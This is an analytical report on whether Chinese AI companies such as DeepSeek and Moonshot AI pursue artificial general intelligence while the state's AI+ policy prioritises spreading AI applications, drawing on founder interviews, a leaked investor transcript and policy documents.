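# Chinese AI labs that aim for AGI in a state that prioritises AI applications

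## Background: the companies, the state bodies and the two goals

The founders of several leading Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The central government's main AI policy instead directs officials to spread AI through industry, science, consumption, public services and government. The State Council (China's cabinet) set out this policy, called the "AI+" initiative, in August 2025. A country can pursue both goals at once, but they compete for money, chips and engineers, and success means something different for each.

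DeepSeek, the best known of these companies, raised outside money for the first time in 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in the spring that AGI research would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). In July the state-owned outlet Yicai cited a transcript of a four-hour investor meeting in which Liang made the same point (Reuters, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). Bloomberg has not verified that transcript (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*), but it had itself reported a similar pledge to investors.

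Officials at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning agency, use a different measure of progress: how widely AI is used. Their data put AI's "penetration rate" in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Two days after that report, *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), gave much lower numbers for manufacturing. Larger manufacturers had AI in 34.2% of key uses in the first half of 2026, and only 10.6% of them had changed their business with large models. Xinhua did not explain what counts as penetration, and the two sets of figures very likely measure different things. But both measure use, so neither would change if a Chinese company trained a far more capable model that no factory installed.

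### Terms

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. In *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology loosely defined it to Kuo as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. The newsletter ChinaTalk meant something stronger in an essay from early 2025: systems that surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains, probably within years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, so a company could meet his description and still be well short of ChinaTalk's.

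In this report, a lab is a company or company unit that trains its own large general models. A frontier model is a general model at or near the highest capability at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies and officials usually call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data private. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run models.

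The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks where older systems handled one, such as recognising faces. The Georgetown analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, think the distinction is a distraction. They told Kuo that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the phrase for the concept that Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI, and that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably in the thousands of documents their team has read. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), prefers the reading "general-purpose AI" for the government's current five-year plan. ChinaTalk pointed out that an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily also explained the phrase by contrast with specialised AI, a few months after the Politburo,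 the Party's top policy body, first used it in 2023.

Hannas and Chang are persuasive about what researchers mean by the phrase. Liang, for example, clearly uses it to mean AGI rather than a versatile office assistant. Their evidence is weaker for officials, who took up the phrase a few months after ChatGPT appeared and may have wanted a name for chatbots of that kind. Heide sensibly argues in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the translation depends on context. An official text that contains the phrase therefore proves little unless we also know what officials request in the rest of the sentence and what they did next.

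### The companies

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded in 2023 and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous in early 2025 for V3 and R1, cheap models that came close to the best American ones. According to Fan and Li, its first outside funding round closed in June 2026 and raised $7 billion from backers including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund). This state fund is separate from the older "Big Fund" for the chip industry. During the talks, TMTPost had named the Big Fund as a likely investor.

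Moonshot AI is a start-up led by Yang Zhilin. Alibaba was a large early investor. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has adapted them to Chinese-made chips. It has raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and several state-led funds. The other three companies are much bigger, and AI is only one of their businesses. Alibaba runs online shops and China's best-known cloud service, designs its own AI chips and trains its own models. ByteDance owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat. Alibaba and Tencent compete with the start-ups and also provide a good part of their funding.

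### The state bodies

The Communist Party has final authority over policy. The Politburo, whose 24 members come from the Party, the state and the military, sets high-level policy with its smaller Standing Committee and, above all, Xi Jinping. Party commissions and the State Council then carry it out, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*.

The ministries sit under the State Council. The NDRC draws up economic plans and coordinates AI+. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that NDRC officials said in November 2026 they would deepen the initiative through 2030. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with factories, telecoms and software. It has published a list of more than 1,000 promising industrial uses of AI, backed 18 pilot zones and set up the 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) national AI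 fund, according to *突出赋能应用 “人工智能+”向纵深推进* (2026) in the trade newspaper China Commercial News (中国商报). The Ministry of Commerce handles trade, foreign investment and China's export controls, so it has a say when a lab wants to move technology abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer.

The state body leading AI policy has changed since 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated it. From 2020 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, dominated AI policy, mostly out of concern for control over information. The NDRC, the state's economic planner, rose after ChatGPT's release, when growth was weak. The Carnegie Endowment dates its rise partly from the 2023 rules on generative AI, which the NDRC signed second, ahead of five other agencies. In China the order of signatures is a sign of rank. Putting an economic planner in charge would make sense if the leadership sees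 AI chiefly as a source of growth. The NDRC would be a less natural choice to run a crash research programme, although it could certainly help to pay for one.

### How much each kind of document weighs

Arguments about Chinese intentions often rest on a phrase in an official text, and these texts differ widely in force. In *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 337,056 central directives from 1949 to 2023. They rank laws and decisions of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, highest, followed by regulations from the State Council or the Party's central office, and then ministries' rules. They also sort directives by what the wording demands of the officials who receive them, which can be very little even in a high-ranking document. Passages in which the government "encourages" and "supports" something give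 permission, while those that set a target and tie officials' performance ratings to it are orders. Others forbid, urge flexible experiment, or leave the matter deliberately vague.

Politburo sessions carry high authority but settle few details. After an ordinary meeting, the Party publishes a short readout. Officials give it more weight than a remark by any single leader because a committee has approved the text. The Politburo also holds "collective study sessions", where an outside expert leads a discussion. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, these can signal what the leadership considers important. Neither format normally comes with a budget or a deadline. Ministries, local governments and the Party press later work out what the leadership's statements require.

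A State Council "opinion" is, despite its name, an instruction to officials. The one behind AI+, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is addressed to every provincial government and ministry, but not to companies. In it the State Council set targets for 2027 and 2030, made the NDRC responsible for coordination and told each region to adapt the work to local conditions. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee put the Party's own authority behind the policy by issuing, jointly with the State Council, a further set of opinions on technology-led growth that again stressed AI+.

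The five-year plan has the widest reach. The Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan and the NPC approves it. The NPC wrote this procedure into law in March 2026, on the same day it approved the plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The consultancy China Policy, in *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?* (2026), expects the law to take discretion away from local governments and ministries that used to adjust plans to suit themselves.

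Some parts of the plan are more binding than others. In Euclera's English translation, planners commit the country to about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations. Superiors can check whether officials meet targets like those. For general AI, planners call only for exploring paths to it and give no number. Elsewhere, in a list of brain-science tasks, they go further and say the country will build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but they give no number or date. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that the clause on exploration still matters because the plan usually feeds into the promotion criteria of provincial leaders. That is plausible for targets, but it is hard to see how anyone would grade a governor on exploration. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that five-year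 plans have long been high-level guidance more than planning. The premier's annual work report gives a better idea of what is urgent this year, and Costigan noted that the 2026 report left out general AI.

Municipal measures rank lowest but are often the most concrete. Weeks after the Politburo's 2023 readout, the city government of Beijing, where many of the labs have their offices, issued measures on general AI. Heide describes plans for subsidised compute through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud unit and a local supercomputing centre, with priority for the city's own model developers. These measures commit only one city, and they are evidence of the central leadership's views only to the extent that the city read those views correctly.

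### Dates, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: the State Council issues its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).
- October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- April 2023: the Politburo uses the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a readout for the first time.
- May 2023: Beijing's city government issues its measures on general AI.
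- July 2023: seven agencies issue rules on generative AI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- August 2025: the State Council issues the AI+ opinions.
- October 2025: the Party publishes its proposal for the five-year plan, the CCP Central Committee's *Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2025).
- March 2026: the NPC approves the plan.
- June 2026: DeepSeek closes its first outside funding round.
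- July 2026: DeepSeek suspends a second round.
- October 2026: the Party and the State Council issue joint opinions that stress AI+.

### What "China wants AGI" can mean

The claim that China wants AGI may refer to a company's aim, a leader's belief or a funded state programme. Writers often treat evidence of one as proof of another.

A company's aim is the easiest to establish, because founders state it and outsiders can check whether hiring, research and spending match. Liang told investors that AGI came first, which is some evidence that he meant it, since investors would obviously want to hear about revenue.

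China's leadership would count as believing in AGI if Xi, or enough of the people around him, expected it within the period they plan for and thought that much depended on who has it. Outsiders can only guess at this from speeches, official meeting summaries and guest lists. Even leaders who believed in AGI might leave the work to private firms, or decide that factories need the chips more.

A funded state programme needs a named goal, money and officials who answer for the result. AI+ has all three, and its goal is to spread the use of AI. An AGI programme of similar size should leave traces in budgets, construction and appointments, although parts of it could be secret. A government might fund one without much faith in AGI, as insurance in case the Americans are right about it.

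The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek makes it easy to confuse the company's goal with the state's. DeepSeek's founder puts AGI first, and the fund's managers were at least willing to accept that priority when they invested. But their investment doesn't show that the state has adopted it, just as the battery maker CATL's investment in DeepSeek doesn't show that the battery industry has an AGI programme.

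Much of the published disagreement comes down to whether companies' behaviour shows what the state wants. ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that founders such as Liang and Yang dream of AGI while policymakers want practical results. It found no central push for AGI and no clear evidence that senior officials expect it soon. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues instead that the government has fused AGI and practical deployment into a single state-directed project. It relies on policy documents and industry behaviour, but industry behaviour is evidence of the state's goals only if the state is directing it. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argued in the DigiChina forum that the state mostly does not direct firms. He said officials do not instruct them to build particular models, but use procurement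 rules and subsidies to make it cheap to go along with national priorities.

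## DeepSeek: what it says about AGI and how it acts on it

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek under that name in May 2023 and has said since then that the company exists to build AGI. Outsiders can compare that claim with three and a half years of the company's conduct.

### What Liang has said since 2023

Liang gives few interviews, and both of the long ones were with the same reporter at Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) asked whether DeepSeek would train a general model or one for finance. Liang replied, "We're going to do AGI," by which the company meant human-level AI. He thought that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were probably a necessary step, because he suspected that human thinking is a process of putting language together. When 于 pressed him for a commercial reason, he said there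 probably wasn't one, since basic research earns a poor return, and that his motive was curiosity.

By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had released V2, a model cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* has the full conversation in English. Liang's best-known line, "our destination is AGI", was his answer when asked why DeepSeek had designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open-weight model. He said copying made sense for a company that wanted to ship applications quickly, but one that wanted AGI had to get more capability out of limited resources. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, twice as much because their architecture and training were weaker and twice again because they used data less efficiently. He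 thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, but expected it within his lifetime. He also gave a national motive that he had not stressed in 2023. Chinese companies had relied on other people's inventions for thirty years, and he wanted them to start contributing some of their own.

Liang made his longest statement at the investor meeting on 20 May 2026, and he did not mean to publish it. The 42-page transcript leaked in July. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, looked into its origin. According to a note in the file, speech-recognition software transcribed the recording and an AI system tidied the text, without marking who was speaking. 姚 could not find the audio. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the document is authentic.

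Still, there are good reasons to trust the gist. An institution that invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the contents were genuine (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). Bloomberg had also separately reported the pledge two days after the meeting, two months before the leak. The exact wording is much less certain, especially in English. The consultancy Momentum Works translated only 13 answers from the question session and said that some of the rest was sensitive. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, edited a fuller bilingual version that the AI model Claude had translated. A phrase quoted from the meeting may have passed through speech recognition, an AI editor and a translator.

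DeepSeek's goal has stayed the same since 2023, but Liang's ideas about how to reach it have changed considerably. In 2024 he listed multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text) among DeepSeek's three main bets. By 2026 he considered it a useful component for products, and he had ruled out work on video generation and "world models", which simulate physical surroundings. In 2024 he said more investment did not mean more innovation, but two years later he told investors that nearly every gap between Chinese and American AI was due to computing resources.

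### The research thesis

In the transcript Liang compares progress to a staircase, with each step resting on the one below. Language models came first. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, followed in 2025. The step for 2026 was agents, which carry out multi-stage tasks using tools such as a code editor. He expects continual learning next, then models that develop their own successors, and finally embodiment, or AI that acts in the physical world through robots.

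Liang said AI cannot yet replace employees because it does not keep learning on the job, according to a collection of 52 remarks from the meeting that the Chinese outlet elsewhere (别处发生) compiled in July. Today's models do nearly all of their learning in training, and their parameters normally stay fixed afterwards. A user who wants a model to take account of an office's habits, or of last week's mistake, has to supply that information again each time, while a new employee learns such things within weeks and remembers them. Liang would not call any model "next-generation" until it could learn this way.

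He admitted that DeepSeek does not know how to do it. In the Momentum Works translation, he says his researchers have several promising ideas, but neither they nor anyone else has made one work. He warned investors that learning is a problem that may take many technologies to solve, rather than a technology, like agents, that somebody could simply develop. The search needs few chips and no full-time staff, so he lets anyone at the company take part. He compares it to a lucky dip.

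DeepSeek wants each new model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek itself. If a model makes the company's own researchers faster, they finish its successor sooner, and Liang called this the fastest route to AGI. He put coding agents ahead of agents for finance or medicine because, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, they could speed up DeepSeek's research as well as improve its products. So far the models help only when they work together with people.

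An investor asked whether AGI would then arrive without any critical point. Liang agreed that it would, but said that progress could become non-linear. If each model cut the time needed to build the next one by a fifth, for example, the gap between models would shrink from twelve months to under ten, and then to under eight. Progress would keep speeding up, but no single model would be a turning point. Liang uses the word "singularity" for the stage at which models can develop their own successors, but in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) he describes even this as a long and gradual change. He thinks that a model could by then do almost everything that people can do, which is as close as he came to defining AGI.

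Liang puts embodied AI last because building it by hand would be slow and exhausting, and he would rather have a system that can already do research take over much of the work. He still thinks AI will end up in robots, since most people need help with physical things like housework and care in old age.

DeepSeek has since loosened this order a little. By November 2026 it had decided to invest in two robotics start-ups, according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* from TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体). It led a funding round worth tens of millions of dollars for one of them, Winverse AI, which works on software "brains" for robots. The Taiwanese financial site cnyes (鉅亨網) relayed mainland reports that DeepSeek had also begun hiring for embodied AI in mid-November. The known sums are very small compared with the capital DeepSeek had just raised, so this looks more like a hedge than a new plan.

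The thesis depends heavily on the claim that general intelligence will follow easily once models can learn continually. Liang explained why continual learning would speed up research but said much less about why the rest of the problem should then be easy. The work under way in May was also a long way from self-improving machines. Liang said about half of the core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing and checking the examples a model learns from. Still, DeepSeek's published research does follow the staircase. In September more than 130 authors, including Liang, described a system for training agents that ran over 380,000 "sandboxes" at once at its peak, cnyes reported. A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment where an agent can try things out without doing damage.

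The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked text. This may mean little, since such meetings are mostly about money. But Liang was describing models that build their own successors, a prospect that many AI safety researchers find especially worrying, and apparently nobody in the audience asked about it. The silence also fits the company's mission statement, which ChinaTalk had earlier described as being about curiosity, with no mention of safety. DeepSeek seemed about to say more in September, when *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company would brief the council on AI and security. Xinhua's account of the session named four invited speakers, none of them from DeepSeek.

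### What the goal has cost

Any company can say it aims for AGI, so DeepSeek's statements are better evidence of its aims if it gives something up to act on them. Several of its actions can be used to test this, some much better than others.

DeepSeek went three years without outside investors, at first only partly by choice. Liang told Yu in 2023 that he had approached possible funders, but that venture capitalists wanted products and a way to cash out sooner than a research company could offer. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the company instead. It had the money and already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

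DeepSeek's independence is stronger evidence of its commitment to AGI after R1 came out in January 2025, because by then investors wanted to put money in. DeepSeek turned them away, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, a republished South China Morning Post report. Liang gave no interviews in the month after he became famous, and his name appeared on a technical paper about making models more efficient. A person close to the company doubted that this could last, since better algorithms alone would not keep DeepSeek ahead while bigger models kept improving. About fifteen months later, DeepSeek took outside money. That hardly counts against its AGI goal, which requires a great many chips, but it does mean that DeepSeek could refuse investors only for a time.

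In that first round Liang invested 20 billion yuan of his own money, about 40% of the total. This surely shows confidence in the company, but it was not much of a sacrifice. Leading the round secured his control, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, and by July DeepSeek was seeking new investors at a higher valuation, according to 林 (2026) in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. A founder who cared only about getting richer might well have made the same investment, so it does not prove conviction, though it is often taken as proof. His control matters more for the AGI goal than the amount he invested, because outside shareholders would find it hard to force him to put products first.

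DeepSeek's neglect of its consumer products in 2025 is better evidence. After R1 it suddenly had the huge audience its rivals were fighting for, and it did little to keep those users, though most businesses would find it painful to pass them up. Liang told investors that at one point the company hardly wanted to maintain these users, but they would not go away. ChinaTalk takes this to mean that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products. Liang also treated hallucination, models' tendency to state false things with confidence, as a product problem that the company would fix eventually but did not consider a priority.

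This evidence is now somewhat out of date. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026) reports that DeepSeek put its app, website, developer platform and agent software into a new product department in October 2026. The agent software, called Harness, had 1.54 million daily users by early November and about 35,000 plug-ins from outside developers. The team has opened an account on the video site Bilibili to show ordinary users how Harness works, and it plans a plug-in market with rewards for contributors. The head of the department, Cui Tianyi, joined from the trading firm Jane Street in March to run the Harness team, two months before Liang told investors in May that products were by-products.

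He could fairly reply that an agent tool is part of the main line of research and that his researchers can use it. 李 expects harder choices when product work and basic research need the same engineers.

Liang also said that assigned work should fill no more than half of an employee's time. Staff can spend the rest on whatever they think important, nobody has performance targets, and few people work overtime. For a company that is short of chips and behind its American rivals, this would be a wasteful way to organise research unless it expected breakthroughs. Almost all of the evidence comes from Liang, who has an interest in attracting recruits, and it is a little hard to reconcile with half of the core researchers labelling data. But at least one good example supports it: multi-head latent attention, the design behind V2's low prices, began as one young researcher's own idea. The company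 then formed a team that spent months getting it to work, and it cut the memory needed for that part of the model to between 5% and 13% of what the usual method takes, according to the introduction to the 2024 interview.

Giving away model weights probably costs DeepSeek less than one would think. Its main income comes from its API, through which other companies pay to use its models over the internet. Liang said he sets the price so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. Outsiders can offer a rival service with the same weights, but they run the models less efficiently and cannot make money at that price. By this account, open weights do DeepSeek no harm as long as it is content with a moderate profit. In 2024 he had said that open source cost the company nothing, brought it respect and made it attractive to work for.

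The low prices look like more of a sacrifice. Liang believed that customers would use the API about as much if its price doubled. If he was right, doubling it would have nearly doubled API revenue. He told investors that he preferred to keep the models affordable and that restraint improved the odds of reaching AGI. In August, however, DeepSeek raised its API prices overall and introduced higher rates for busy hours, and from November it charged for web-search tools, 钛媒体 reported.

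### The commercial case for AGI

Liang also gave his audience commercial reasons to invest. He thought sales to businesses could reach several hundred million dollars in 2026. In the 凤凰网科技 version, he said the company's cash flow could more or less turn positive at a billion dollars in sales. If AI stopped improving, DeepSeek would focus entirely on selling API access, and he believed even this could support a listed company. 林 quotes him as saying that DeepSeek has always been commercialising, but without making that its goal.

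The fallback is consistent with the AGI pledge because it applies only if technical progress stops. It also makes the pledge easier for investors to accept, since they can expect to own a decent software business even if AGI never comes. But it is somewhat at odds with the principle of no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation that Sinocism's Chinese source attributes to Liang. By June, DeepSeek had already dropped the rule against fundraising and was preparing for a stock-market listing planned for 2027.

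The AGI goal also helps the company recruit and manage staff. In 2024 the interviewer asked how a firm that avoided publicity could attract the best people, and Liang answered that they want to work on the hardest problems. At the investor meeting he said that he could not compromise on only one thing, keeping the team together, and that if he managed it he would certainly achieve AGI. The company has no targets and little hierarchy, so it relies on a shared purpose for much of what managers do elsewhere. Liang would therefore have reason to talk about AGI even if he privately doubted it.

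The AGI goal has also become a good thing to tell investors. In 2023, by Liang's own account, his plan to put research first put venture capitalists off. Three years later he repeated the plan to people who were about to supply tens of billions of yuan. He suspended the second round when the transcript leaked, but cnyes carried a report that talks had resumed by early August, and the round reached about 105.5 billion yuan, roughly double the original plan. The 2023 interview and the refusals of 2025 are therefore better evidence of whether Liang means it than anything he said in May 2026, because they came when the AGI goal was still bad for business or when he was turning money down.

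### "A single cent"

Near the end of the question session, someone asked whether DeepSeek had a model to learn from, such as Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory that invented the transistor. Liang said it did not, because Bell Labs had no need to make money, whereas DeepSeek has to survive as a company and the government would not give him "a single cent".

This did not stay literally true for long, because the national AI fund supplied about 2% of the first funding round. But a fund that buys shares expects a return, and Liang may have meant only that he could not count on subsidies or a rescue.

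ChinaTalk also advises against taking the remark literally. It suggests that Liang was probably reassuring investors that he would look after their money while he pursued AGI. This is convincing, because the rest of his answer is about survival and why business customers matter. ChinaTalk's other argument, that the Communist Party has the power to coerce a small lab, is less convincing. That power does not show whether the state pays for DeepSeek's research, since governments regularly restrict companies they have never funded. ChinaTalk also paraphrases Liang as saying that no money would come if the company failed, a condition missing from the Momentum Works translation.

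The remark is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek is independent of the state. It is somewhat better evidence that the government had not promised DeepSeek funding. Liang was asking investors to pay for years of research, so he had good reason to mention such a promise unless officials had told him to keep it quiet. Instead, he said that DeepSeek might one day have to rely on income from its business customers.

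## Moonshot AI and the other labs: how widely the AGI goal is shared

Liang Wenfeng could be an exception, a rich founder who funded research out of curiosity until it became too expensive. But Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, also says he is building AGI, and he has depended on outside funding from the start.

### Yang's plan

Yang was born in 1992, studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, with spells at Google Brain and Meta. One of his best-known papers, on a model called Transformer-XL, showed how a language model could take more of the preceding text into account, which later became Moonshot's speciality. According to a September 2026 profile in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Apple tried to hire him, but he thought large companies were too slow at turning research into products. He started Recurrent AI, which raised nearly $100 million, and left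 it in early 2023 to found Moonshot. ChatGPT had convinced him that data, computing power and training methods were finally good enough.

Yang explained his plan in a February 2024 interview, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Asked whether a model company should pitch investors on AGI or on a hugely popular app, he said that AGI and the product were both goals in themselves, and that he wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism with ByteDance's business sense. He thought a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI, because progress would eventually depend on learning from them. Liang, by contrast, told his investors that products were by-products.

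Yang had three milestones in mind. The first was long context, the ability of a model to take a large amount of material into account at once. He compared context to a computer's memory, and said that a context of a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) would solve today's problems. The second was a single "world model" that would handle text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The third was AI that could keep improving without new data from people. He described current AI as a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation had to run with the data cable unplugged.

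In another interview at about the same time, with Tencent News, he estimated that the last two milestones would take two to three years. He expected "some degree of AGI" within three years, or by early 2027. By this he meant AI that could do many of the things people do, perhaps better.

Progress on context has been slower than he hoped. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, could handle 200,000 Chinese characters at its release in October 2023 and, by the company's count, 2 million a few months later. Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026, takes a million tokens, or roughly 2 million Chinese characters. K3 understands images and video as well as text, so the second milestone is perhaps half done. Moonshot has made its most interesting progress on the third, after a change of direction that had drawbacks for the company.

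### From K1 to K3

During 2024 Moonshot behaved much more like a consumer internet company than an AGI lab. It raised over $1.3 billion, spent heavily on advertising and claimed 36 million monthly users by November. Caixin reports that after DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned its K1 model and put its resources into a more ambitious one, K2. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, fell from third among Chinese chatbots by monthly users in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025.

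Moonshot abandoned a model, wasting the work that went into it, and let rivals overtake it in popularity. This is the best evidence that the AGI goal has influenced how the company spends its money, but the timing weakens it considerably. Investors had already lost interest in user numbers and wanted stronger models, so Yang was giving up a strategy that he would have struggled to fund anyway. DeepSeek, by contrast, neglected its users when it had plenty of them.

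Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report, says the model had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them at a time. The report describes a system for generating artificial training data for agents, and a later stage of training in which the model acted in real and simulated environments. This somewhat reduced the model's reliance on data supplied by people, since it learned partly from its own attempts. People still had to design the environments and decide what counted as success.

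K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. In its release announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said that K3 gets about two and a half times as much as K2 out of the same amount of computing. It also admitted that K3 trailed the best American models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference.

Yang said in 2026 that AI would increasingly lead the research on new models. The K3 announcement offers some support for this. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which is rewriting the small programs that run calculations on a chip to make them faster. Moonshot also reported that K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrain Bench, which tests whether an AI system can improve another language model by training it further. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 34.6 and Claude Fable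 5 scored 41.4.

Kernel work is valuable, and good kernel engineers are scarce. The work is also unusually easy to automate, because anyone can measure whether a program runs faster and still gives the right answer. Choosing which architecture to try next is a different kind of task, and nothing in the announcement suggests that K3 did it. Yang's claim is therefore reasonable as a forecast, but it poorly describes how Moonshot made K3.

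### Paying for AGI with foreign customers

In the 2024 interview, Yang estimated that AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars. He did not expect anyone to provide that much at once, and thought the business would have to earn the money for each further stage. Moonshot's commercial growth therefore fits the aim as he originally described it.

Much of that growth has come from abroad. Moonshot released its K2.5 model in January 2026, and within about 20 days the model had brought in more revenue than the company earned in all of 2025 (TechNode, 2026). Cheng reported in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* that the number of paying users had quadrupled and that overseas revenue had passed domestic revenue. In *Moonshot AI*, the research firm Sacra puts the company's annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) at $200 million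 in April, $300 million in June and $1 billion in August. Sacra links the jump after June to the launch of K3, which increased demand for Moonshot's paid subscriptions and hosted models.

Chinese customers pay very little for chatbots and other text models, so a lab that wants to support itself through sales has to find customers abroad. Yang also told interviewers in 2024 that AGI would be global and that no AGI company could survive for long in a single protected market. Selling abroad therefore fits his AGI goal, but it does not serve the state's goal of spreading AI through Chinese industry.

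Serving customers does compete with training the next model, though, because the same chip can't do both at once. Curry (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* that demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions. The company may have done this because it had no chips to spare, rather than to protect its research.

Moonshot's licensing terms suggest a way around the problem. Anyone can download K3, but a company that earns more than $20 million a year by hosting it must share up to 30% of that revenue with Moonshot. In September Moonshot was discussing such deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). If the deals went through, American cloud companies would run K3 on their own chips and pay Moonshot for it, and Moonshot could keep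 more of its hardware for training. In 2024 Yang said it would be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away, but that laggards might do so. By that logic, it was sensible for Moonshot to open K3, since it admits it is behind.

Customers have probably started to influence what Moonshot builds. Its October upgrade was better at coding, financial research and 3D design, and the company deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Liang put coding ahead of finance because coding tools make his own researchers faster. It is hard to see a similar reason for Moonshot to work on financial research, except that financial firms pay well. In July Moonshot launched two credit cards with the Agricultural Bank of China and American Express that reward spending with Kimi memberships. The cards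 don't seem to be a step towards AGI, and they suggest that Moonshot regards the product as an end in itself.

Moonshot's sales are still far below tens of billions of dollars, so Yang also needs investors. In May the company raised over $2 billion from backers including the food-delivery company Meituan and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile. It has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing that could raise $3 billion, when investors were valuing it at $50 billion. Moonshot first had to unwind its overseas holding company to satisfy Chinese regulators, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Yang owns about 51.8% of the domestic company, according to corporate filings. On those figures he would still hold nearly half after the listing, so shareholders who disliked his priorities would have trouble changing them.

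### What the other companies say and spend

Alibaba has the most ambitious stated goal of any large Chinese company. At its cloud conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu said that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a first step towards the final goal of superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, and Wu said it would add to this.

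Alibaba's budget is enormous, but it is weak evidence of an AGI goal. The company rents out computing power, so its new data centres would earn money even if AI only helped factories and shops. Wu may well believe what he said, but he was speaking to cloud customers, and the budget would make sense even if he didn't believe it.

Alibaba's researchers have talked in similar terms. In January 2026, several labs met at Tsinghua for a summit called AGI-Next. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, predicted there that "AI training AI" would become a reality, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). Lin left Alibaba two months later and founded a start-up with money from Tencent.

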